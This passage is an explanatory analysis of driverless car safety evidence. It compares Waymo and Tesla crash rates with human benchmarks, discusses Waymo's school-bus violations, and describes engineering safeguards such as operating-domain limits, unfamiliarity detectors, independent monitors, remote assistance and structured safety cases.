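Case reports are weak evidence of how often a failure happens, because they depend on who was watching. Austin's 24 violations were found in a school district that has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. Los Angeles also has Waymos and has far more schools, but its school district said it had no documented incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The cars may behave better there, or fewer people may be recording them. NHTSA opened its first investigation because of a single media report, and reasoned that a fleet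 driving two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), which closed the Cruise investigation, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision and three in an injury. Even a complete list of such conflicts would not give the risk per encounter without the number of pedestrians the cars passed safely.

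The published accounts do not include the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered, so they also can't show whether the cars did better or worse than human drivers. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had no connection with Waymo. Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny share of the total, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic. Those violations would mean a failure rate of one in ten if the cars had encountered 240 stopped school buses by mid-January, and one in a thousand if they had encountered 24,000.

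## Crash rates of driverless fleets

If a company publishes how far its driverless cars have travelled, anyone can calculate their crash rate per mile and compare it with the rate for human drivers. American operators do not have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo has done so in enough detail for a thorough comparison.

### Making the two rates comparable

Comparing the crash rate of a driverless fleet with that of human drivers requires crash counts and miles driven for both. Most of the difficulty is in making the two crash counts comparable.

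Until June 2025, NHTSA's crash-reporting order covered almost any contact or damage. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. In 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so researchers usually compare crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, although measuring the rate of these crashes takes more miles. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company judged 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions.

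Police records also omit many crashes by human drivers. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. To correct for this, researchers divide the police count by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47 per cent. Waymo's current figure is 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the correction, it would be about 74 per cent.

Comparisons with human drivers can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A fleet's rate counts crashed vehicles, because it includes every crash that one of its cars was in. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's rate with the number of human crashes per mile makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

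The human crash rate used for comparison must also come from similar roads. Waymo uses crash and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common on dense city streets than in quiet suburbs.

### Waymo's figures

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published two peer-reviewed comparisons of driverless and human crash rates. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025).

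By the end of June 2026, the total was 271.3 million miles across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from applying the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, to Waymo's crashes and treating the human benchmark as exact.

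| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction, with 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent (79 to 85) |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 per cent (85 to 97) |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. But the figure for serious injuries depends on only three crashes, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

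The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused an injury, against 169 expected, and those 88 make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. Jang looked at rear-end crashes involving an injury, a tow or an airbag across all American driverless fleets. For every 100 in which the driverless car was hit from behind, there were about 12 in which it hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Waymo's cars were still in fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected, which does not support the common complaint that cautious robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit more often.

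### A second count, and insurance claims

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers for the insurer-funded IIHS. They removed minor crashes from the driverless data rather than adding unreported crashes to the human data. They read the companies' written accounts of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024 and dropped about a quarter, for example because a person had been driving. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and at least two of the three researchers had to agree. They concluded that 22 per cent would or possibly would have been reported.

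That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own figures. But the rates behind the two percentages are far apart:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis: fleet / humans | IIHS analysis: fleet / humans |
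|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.28 / 1.49 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.25 / 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.31 / 1.27 |

The fleet's rates differ mainly because Waymo counts every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out minor complaints. In Phoenix, the correction for unreported crashes explains the gap between the rates for human drivers, since 1.33 divided by 0.68 is 1.96. In San Francisco, the same correction gives only 1.87, and Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets its cars use.

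Waymo's choice of benchmark is the better match in principle, because its cars were mostly in the city. But it also gives the company the most favourable result and relies on a statistical adjustment. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the lower benchmark of 1.87 instead lowers the reduction in San Francisco from 90 to 64 per cent, which is still large.

The IIHS study's method is independent, but its mileage figures and crash accounts come from the companies. The wording of those accounts can affect how crashes are classified. Jang had a language model classify the accounts and checked the results against separate data on which part of each vehicle was hit. Those data showed the automated car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them because it tended to adopt the company's description. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they relied on the same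 accounts.

Insurance claims avoid this problem, because the person who suffered the loss files them. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo worked together on two studies. In one, covering 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims. In the other, covering 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88 per cent less frequent and bodily injury claims 92 per cent less frequent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Liability claims mostly reflect crashes for which the insured party may have to pay, so they complement the other two methods, which count crashes regardless of fault.

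### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate rate for them. Its total in June 2026 was just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. The required distance rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. According to an Arizona news article, *Data* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled.

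Kalra and Paddock's benchmark is harsh on a fleet, however, because it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, including those on freeways. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer benchmark. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a 1.7 per cent chance of at most one fatal crash over that distance, and a 6 per cent chance of at most two. By the usual 5 per cent standard, a record of one fatal crash would therefore rule out the human rate but a record of two would not, even if the fleet did not cause the additional crash.

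The low rate of serious injuries and the absence of drunk or tired drivers make a low death rate more likely. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries can vary, because deaths depend more on high speeds and unusual sequences of events. The combined total of serious injuries and deaths is also only three.

### Objections to the comparison

*The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.* A fleet can beat this average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for judging how its cars change safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The transport researcher David Zipper, quoted in Fortune (2026), made the related point that it is not known whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The closest study to such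 a comparison is an old one, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), which compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers', and Cruise's was considerably higher. The study included only about a million driverless Waymo miles, but it is a good reason not to apply Waymo's results to other companies.

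*Waymo's roads are easier.* Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads make severe crashes less likely, and neither comparison fully adjusts for this. Time of day may work in the other direction, since 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes but only 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, when driving is generally riskier. Neither study has the mileage by speed limit or hour needed to measure these effects. The published comparisons cover only surface streets, so they provide no evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones.

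Many robotaxis are empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. Jang found that 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of similar human crashes. When he counted only cars with someone aboard, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars affect how often a crash injures someone, not how often a car crashes. Waymo's airbag figures address this problem well, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

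Waymo's software has kept changing, but the company adds up miles from every release since the driverless service began. It argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. Both points are true. About 100 million of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. In Phoenix, Waymo's figures for December and June imply about 12 injury crashes in the 23.5 million miles driven between those months, or 0.5 per million miles, slightly below the earlier rate of 0.58.

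A fleet's overall crash rate can still hide one bad release. If a new version drove 20 million miles at twice the usual injury-crash rate before engineers replaced it, it would cause about 13 extra injury crashes, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles. Waymo says it relies on its internal release process, not these statistics, to decide whether each new version is safe enough.

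*Crash rates may be different in a new city.* In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons and its combined total because its cars had driven too little there. This is statistically sound, but the headline figures therefore omit a city's first months, when unfamiliar streets might cause the most crashes. Waymo has since added Atlanta to the total. In an announcement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the company said that typical drivers there would have been in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance, while its cars had been in none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 per cent chance of the same result. The evidence on crashes with any injury is much stronger, with about seven by June 2026 against 55 expected.

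Early crash rates from a new city mostly reflect chance because they are based on few crashes. In Austin, the IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### What the regulator collects

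NHTSA designed its reporting order mainly to find defects, which doesn't require mileage data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating data collected for one purpose as support for a stronger claim.

The amended order of June 2025 introduced minimum amounts of property damage for reporting a crash, closer to those for police reports. Researchers now have fewer trivial incidents to remove, but a drop in reports after that date does not mean that the cars improved. The operator field can also mislead researchers. Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Tow-aways are also a poor sign of severity, because companies tow slightly damaged cars that can no longer drive themselves.

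Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month, place and type of supervision. Their method requires people to read every crash account, which they call unsustainable as the fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the present system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

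### Tesla's zero

Tesla reported in October 2026 that its cars had driven 3.11 million driverless miles with no injuries. By the zero-failure formula, this result rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one injury per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is below that limit, so Tesla's record does not show that its cars are safer than Waymo's.

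The record is more informative when compared with that of human drivers. Tesla estimates that they would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance. If those estimates are right, a fleet with human crash rates would have about one chance in 9,000 of causing no injury crash, a 1.7 per cent chance of no airbag deployment and a 59 per cent chance of hitting no pedestrian or cyclist. The absence of collisions with pedestrians or cyclists is therefore very weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

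The injury count is also limited to collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Tesla describes a case it left out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone in the SUV went to hospital. With that case included, the record would rule out only injury rates above about 1.5 per million miles. Waymo counts such crashes, and Tesla's rule would remove many of the injuries in Waymo's count, because other drivers hit robotaxis far more often than robotaxis hit them. The comparison with human drivers is fair only if the estimate of 9.1 follows the same rule.

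Tesla includes crashes in which a remote operator was helping or controlling the car. Its total leaves out supervised miles, so it excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars still need a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's monitored cars in Austin had 14 crashes of all kinds in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January.

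The driverless miles are also unevenly spread. About two-thirds come from Austin, and only 113,000 were in rain. No injuries occurred in the rain, but over so few miles that rules out only injury rates above about 27 per million miles, which is nine times Tesla's estimate for human drivers in all conditions.

On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. In late October the driverless total was growing by about half a million miles a week. At that pace the total would have reached roughly 6.5 million by December, so either the service grew much faster or the new figure is a measure of something else.

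### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car was travelling at about 17 miles per hour, and Waymo said it braked to about 6 before the impact (thevergetoday, 2026). The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation.

A crash rate counts injuries, but a company can also make a counterfactual claim about what would have happened in a given crash with someone else at the wheel. For this purpose, Waymo has a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Such a driver is better than average, so outperforming the model is a fairly demanding test, though the result depends on what the model assumes.

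If the Waymo braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needed roughly 3.6 metres and 0.7 seconds to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour. The table gives rough estimates of the impact speed for other drivers who brake equally hard, with the child in the same place.

| Approach speed | Start of braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Same moment as the Waymo | 6 mph |
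| 17 mph | 0.3 seconds later | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.5 seconds later | 17 mph |
| 12 mph | 0.3 seconds later | 2 mph |

A difference of two-tenths of a second in the assumed reaction time can determine whether the human brakes at all before the impact. To set that time, the modeller has to decide when an attentive person would have recognised the danger, which is hard if the child was partly hidden. The last row matters more, because a model that assumes the human was in the Waymo's position at the Waymo's speed compares only their reactions. A careful driver who saw children outside a school might already have slowed to 12 miles per hour, and would then have almost stopped in time despite reacting later. Many human drivers would have gone faster than 17 miles per hour, and the model can't determine which of these drivers is the right comparison.

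Waymo has also used counterfactuals to argue that its software would prevent deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each crash with its software replacing one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Besides the reality gap, this method has a selection problem, because a set of human crashes includes none that only an automated car would cause, such as the Cruise crash in which the car started moving again with a woman underneath.

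### A low average and a repeated failure

Waymo's cars can have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly pass stopped school buses illegally. The crash rate excludes these violations unless they cause a collision. Even if such violations occasionally injured someone, the average crash rate might hardly change.

Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in 100 of them, and hits a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. Over a billion miles, it would pass 1,000 buses illegally and hit one child. At Waymo's present rate, it would also be in about 670 injury crashes of other kinds. If an update made the cars ten times as likely to pass a bus illegally, they would hit nine more children, and the overall injury rate would rise by little more than 1 per cent.

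The average is the right figure for estimating whether a city would have fewer injuries if robotaxis replaced human drivers on the same streets. It is of little use to an engineer checking whether a repair has worked or a parent whose child crosses in front of a bus every morning, who need the number of failures per stopped bus for the current software. A fleet can reduce injuries overall while increasing the risk to one group, and a small group's injuries take a long time to show up in the total. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, but that figure came from three crashes, and its confidence interval ran from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. More than 200 million miles later, Waymo's own count was nine injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected. No comparable count exists for children at school buses or workers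 in a closed lane.

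## Safeguards for situations no test contained, and the decision to release

A company with a low crash rate and a large library of test scenarios still may not know what its cars will do in a situation nobody tested. It therefore adds safeguards meant to limit harm in any situation. Each safeguard fails in some circumstances, so before a release someone has to judge whether the car is safe enough with all of them in place.

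### Limits on where and when the car drives

The simplest safeguard is to keep the car away from conditions its makers don't trust it to handle. The software compares the map, the time, the weather and its own sensor readings with the ODD, and rejects or reroutes any trip that would go outside the ODD. In Zhao and colleagues' formula for the overall failure rate, an ODD limit sets the share of driving in one type of situation to zero, so failures in that situation no longer add to the rate. Engineers can add a limit without understanding the fault or retraining anything, which is why Waymo could add limits the same day one of its cars drove into flood water.

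California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, requires a manufacturer to certify that it designed its cars so they can't drive themselves outside their operational design domain (ODD). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces changes that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, in which case the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it operates.

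A limit works only if the car can detect when it is about to cross it. Fog can form halfway through a trip, and the car then has to get off the road in conditions it wasn't designed for. Limits also give little protection against unanticipated circumstances, which can arise on a dry street inside the operational design domain (ODD), as they did for Cruise in San Francisco. The company also loses fares because of each limit, so it has a commercial reason to relax them.

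### Detecting unfamiliar input

A car could slow down or request help in some unforeseen situations if its software could detect that they were unfamiliar. Koopman describes two kinds of unfamiliar input. One lies between groups of training examples, such as a damp road when the data contain only dry and wet roads. The other lies far outside every group, such as a flood or a frozen road.

One common method scores a new input by its distance from the nearest group of training examples, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread within the group). Suppose a sensor rates how wet the road is. On dry training roads the reading averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and on wet ones it averaged 9, with a standard deviation of 1. For a new reading x, the score is:

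score = the smallest value of |x − μ| / σ over all groups

Here μ is a group's average and σ its standard deviation. A damp road with a reading of 5 is 8 standard deviations from the dry group and 4 from the wet one, so it scores 4. A flood with a reading of 20 scores 11. But a dry road with a film of oil might read 1.2 and score only 0.4. The car would treat it as an ordinary dry road because the sensor measures only wetness.

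A real detector can do the same with hundreds of numbers from inside the perception network, adjusting for numbers that tend to rise and fall together. The result is called the Mahalanobis distance. It has the same weakness as the wetness score. A construction worker holding a stop sign may look familiar in everything the network measures, even though the combination calls for different driving.

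The network's own confidence in its answer is an easier score to compute. However, a network that must divide 100 per cent among the classes it was trained on might give 97 per cent to "road sign" when shown the woman in the yellow raincoat. Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be over-confident on edge cases, which are the inputs where the score matters most.

Engineers also have to choose the score above which the car reacts. A hypothetical fleet drives two million miles a week and scores ten scenes per mile. It would mishandle one scene in 100,000, or 200 a week. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary scenes and on 3 for the dangerous ones.

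| Threshold | Dangerous scenes missed per week | Needless alerts per week | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 of 200 | 455,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 3 | 100 of 200 | 27,000 | 1 in 270 |
| 4 | 168 of 200 | 630 | 1 in 21 |

At a threshold of 3, the detector misses half of the dangerous scenes and still raises a needless alert every 74 miles. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches 68 more dangerous scenes a week but adds about 6,300 alerts for each one. That may be worthwhile if the car reacts to an alert by easing off the accelerator for two seconds, but not if it stops in traffic. A company can therefore use several thresholds, so that the car responds mildly to a moderate score and stops only for a very high one. If the company sends every alert to a person, that person will see hundreds of false alarms for each real one and may stop checking carefully, as happens with safety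 drivers.

The imaginary detector in the table is better than those in two experiments with driving data. In one, Stocco and colleagues tested a small car in simulation and then on a real track. Among the conditions the car had passed in simulation, the uncertainty score flagged 84 per cent of those it failed on the track, but also 34 per cent of those it passed there. At the same false-alarm rate, the imaginary detector would catch more than 99 per cent of the dangerous scenes.

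The other experiment scored danger rather than unfamiliarity. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes papers on vehicle regulation, summarises an October 2026 presentation by the European Commission on SHRP2, a large set of recordings of ordinary people's driving. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A score that used the distance to the vehicle ahead rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time (an "area under the curve" of 0.883). The equivalent figure for the detector in the table would be 98 per cent. If these scores also followed bell curves, a threshold with as few false alarms as the table's middle row would catch only about 9 per cent of crashes.

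The miss rate is also much harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. Engineers have plenty of ordinary driving on which to measure false alarms. To measure misses, they need examples of unfamiliar danger, and they only have examples that someone has already met or imagined. A detector that catches 90 per cent of animals, fallen cargo and snow may catch a much smaller share of the dangers that were not among the test examples.

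### Independent monitors

A monitor is the kind of simpler second program that Koopman and Wagner wanted to run alongside the learned one, with the power to overrule it. For example, it could brake whenever the nearest object in the car's path is closer than the car's stopping distance:

d = vt + v² / 2a

With a speed v of 40 kilometres an hour, a response time t of 0.2 seconds and braking a of 7 metres per second squared, d is 11 metres. This monitor doesn't need to identify the object. If the lidar detects something solid in the lane, the monitor brakes, even if the perception software has labelled it a road sign.

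The rule still only partly protects the woman in the raincoat. While she waits on the kerb, she isn't in the car's path, so the monitor does nothing. If she steps out ten metres ahead, it brakes at once and the car hits her at about 14 kilometres an hour instead of 40. A system that had recognised her as a pedestrian might have slowed earlier and missed her. Engineers could widen the zone to include the kerb, but the car would then brake for every lamp post.

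In their safety-case templates for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a monitor into separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The stopping-distance rule is a behaviour guard, and an unfamiliarity score could be part of an environment guard.

The Tempe crash provides some evidence for monitors, since the Volvo's separate factory braking system would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg. Uber had switched that system off, so the case also shows that a company may disable a monitor it finds troublesome.

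The benefit of a monitor depends on how often it fails at the same time as the main system. Suppose the main system mishandles one in 10,000 dangerous situations and the monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in about one in a million. But if half of the main system's failures come from spray on a sensor that the monitor also uses, both fail in about one in 20,000, and the monitor only halves the risk. Separate sensors help, though heavy rain can degrade several kinds at once. Versions of flight software written by separate teams can also fail together.

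### When stopping is not safe

A monitor also needs something safe to do when it takes over. The emergency manoeuvre should end in a stable state, often with the car stopped. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition or, in newer documents, a mitigated risk condition.

When a robotaxi has a fault or can't interpret its surroundings, stopping is usually reasonable on a quiet street but can be dangerous on a freeway. A driver who comes round a bend at 65 miles per hour and takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 104 metres to stop. If a robotaxi stopped in the lane becomes visible only 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 41 miles per hour. A stopped car can also block an ambulance or strand its passengers on a railway crossing or in rising water. Moving slowly to the shoulder may be safer, but the car then has to keep driving with the same problem.

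Smith, a law professor, has argued for four years that SAE International should set a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition" in J3016, its definitions of the levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must reach this condition by itself, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3. His approach would make it harder for a company to count every halt as a safe stop.

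When many cars stop at once, they can also block each other, as some robotaxis did during the San Francisco power cut. Smith points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent. A company could test for this by simulating the whole fleet and its support staff during an outage, instead of one car at a junction. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A British paper for the same working group listed unresolved questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition and what must happen after a car reaches one.

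### Help from a person at a distance

Of the safeguards, remote assistance comes closest to handling unforeseen situations, because a person can often work out what is happening in a scene that is new to both them and the car. Koopman thinks robotaxis aren't currently viable for general use without remote assistance, except within very tight limits, and he gives four conditions for it to work.

The car has to recognise when it needs help, which depends on the kind of detection described above. The assistant then has to understand the scene. A live picture may not show whether a person lying on the ground tripped or was struck, whether something is under the wheels, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant also needs time, perhaps tens of seconds, and enough control to resolve the problem. Finally, the assistant has to be right. If the car asks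 about the colour of a traffic light because it can't tell, it can't catch a wrong answer.

The car gets the help it needs only if all four conditions hold. Suppose the car asks in 90 per cent of the cases where it needs help, and the assistant then understands the scene in 98 per cent, has enough time and control in 95 per cent and gives the right answer in 99 per cent. All four conditions would hold in only 83 per cent of cases. The largest loss occurs when the car never asks, and more training for assistants can do little about that.

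All four kinds of failure can happen in practice. The car in San Antonio detected the flood water and drove on without stopping. Cruise's staff connected when their car was already dragging the pedestrian. Waymo had too few staff for the power cut, and a Waymo staff member gave a wrong answer about a school bus. Koopman goes further, saying that, in a real sense, every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four kinds. That is true only if failing to ask in time includes emergencies that last less than a second, in which no remote person could have helped. In those emergencies, the car needs better driving or a monitor.

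Employing more assistants improves safety but costs more. If each of 1,000 cars requests one minute of help an hour, about 17 assistants are busy at any time. If a storm makes the cars request help ten times as often, the company needs about 167. It can pay to keep extra assistants on standby for such days or limit the service when they come, but the business depends on having far fewer assistants than cars.

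Companies also differ in how much control they give the remote person. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff don't drive the cars, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a report by Electrek. The staff make recommendations that the car can accept or reject. Waymo described one exception, in which a trained employee can move a stuck car at up to 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles, but said nobody had used this tool outside training.

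Tesla's remote operators do drive its cars, and by September 2026 the company's reports to NHTSA included five crashes that happened after an operator had taken control. Two were the collisions with a fence and a construction barrier in Austin, at 8 and 9 miles per hour. In May 2026, a car in Houston hit a tree stump. In August, an operator in Dallas moved a car forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV and touched the SUV at about 0.4 miles per hour, and another in Austin hit a dumpster at about 1 mile per hour.

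These crashes show that a person can misjudge distances over a data link, but not how often this happens, because Tesla doesn't disclose how many times its operators take over. Operators also tend to take over when a car is already stuck in a tight space, where any driver is more likely to scrape something. Waymo's method avoids this kind of error because the car still controls the steering and can reject advice that would make it hit an obstacle. The method protects less against wrong answers to factual questions. In the school-bus case, the agent never touched the controls, but the car passed the bus because the agent answered "No".

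### Turning incidents into tests

When the other safeguards fail, the company can still try to prevent a repeat. Engineers reconstruct the incident from the car's log, reproduce it in simulation, vary it and add the variations to their regression tests. They vary it because a test of the original sequence would show only that the car no longer fails in that one case. After the Cruise crash, for example, useful tests would include people lying in front of, beside and behind the car, after collisions with it and with other vehicles.

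Koopman argues that companies should fix an edge case when they first see it, rather than after an embarrassing news story, and should look for others before they cause harm. To do that, they need records of events in which luck prevented harm. Regulators have tried several ways to get these records.

California has dropped its disengagement reports. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports gave it no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must instead report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and system failures. A system failure must be reported when a test driver takes over because of "a malfunction or degradation" that keeps the system from driving reliably.

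The new definition excludes needless takeovers by nervous drivers, but it may also exclude some important ones. Under ISO 21448, a car that mistakes a woman for a road sign has a functional insufficiency, not a malfunction. If a safety driver takes over gently before the car reaches her, the company could argue that it doesn't have to report the takeover. The error would appear in the hard-braking reports only if someone braked hard.

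The federal regulator, NHTSA, has kept its crash-reporting order while removing requirements it considers unnecessary, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. A crash report can help other companies only if it explains what happened, and Tesla has withheld the narratives from its reports, which may leave other companies little to use. Even a perfect reporting system can record a hazard only after someone has encountered it, and with a heavy tail of rare hazards, most of the remaining ones will not have occurred yet.

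### The safety case

Before release, a company has to combine test results, crash rates and safeguards into one judgement. Many now do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", is too vague for any test to support directly. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence. They also require a justification for each step, such as a reason to believe that the smaller claims together cover everything in the larger one.

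They call an objection to a claim a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. This is how one small part of a safety case might look for the pedestrian in the rain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When stopping is physically possible, the car stops for a person who steps off the kerb in rain at least 999 times in 1,000 |
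| Evidence | 3,000 varied simulated crossings in rain, with no failures |
| Reasoning | The zero-failure formula supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence if the simulated crossings represent real ones |
| Objection | The simulated rain may be too thin, and few of the simulated people wear yellow |
| Answer | 60 matched runs on a wet track, using dummies in varied clothing, with no failures |
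| Remaining doubt | 60 runs rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent |

The objection is undercutting, because it leaves open whether the car is safe. A rebutting objection would give evidence that the car is unsafe, such as a road log in which it mistakes someone in yellow for a sign. The company has not fully answered the undercutting objection, because it would need fifty times as many track runs to support the claim with those runs alone. It could do more track runs, find other evidence that the simulated rain is realistic, or withdraw the claim and keep the cars parked when it rains.

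An unanswered doubt also limits confidence in everything that depends on it. Suppose an assessor would be 95 per cent sure of the claim if the simulator were sound, and is 90 per cent sure that it is. The simulation then supports only about 86 per cent confidence in the claim, plus the chance that the simulator is unsound but the claim is still true. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for such calculations are still a research topic. In many cases, people judge whether the remaining doubts are significant without calculating.

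The strength of a safety case depends on how thoroughly people have looked for objections to it. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants to release the car, and they may stop looking once the argument seems convincing. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt, along with untreated hazards and insufficient test coverage. One remedy they suggest is developing a counter-case to try to refute the claim.

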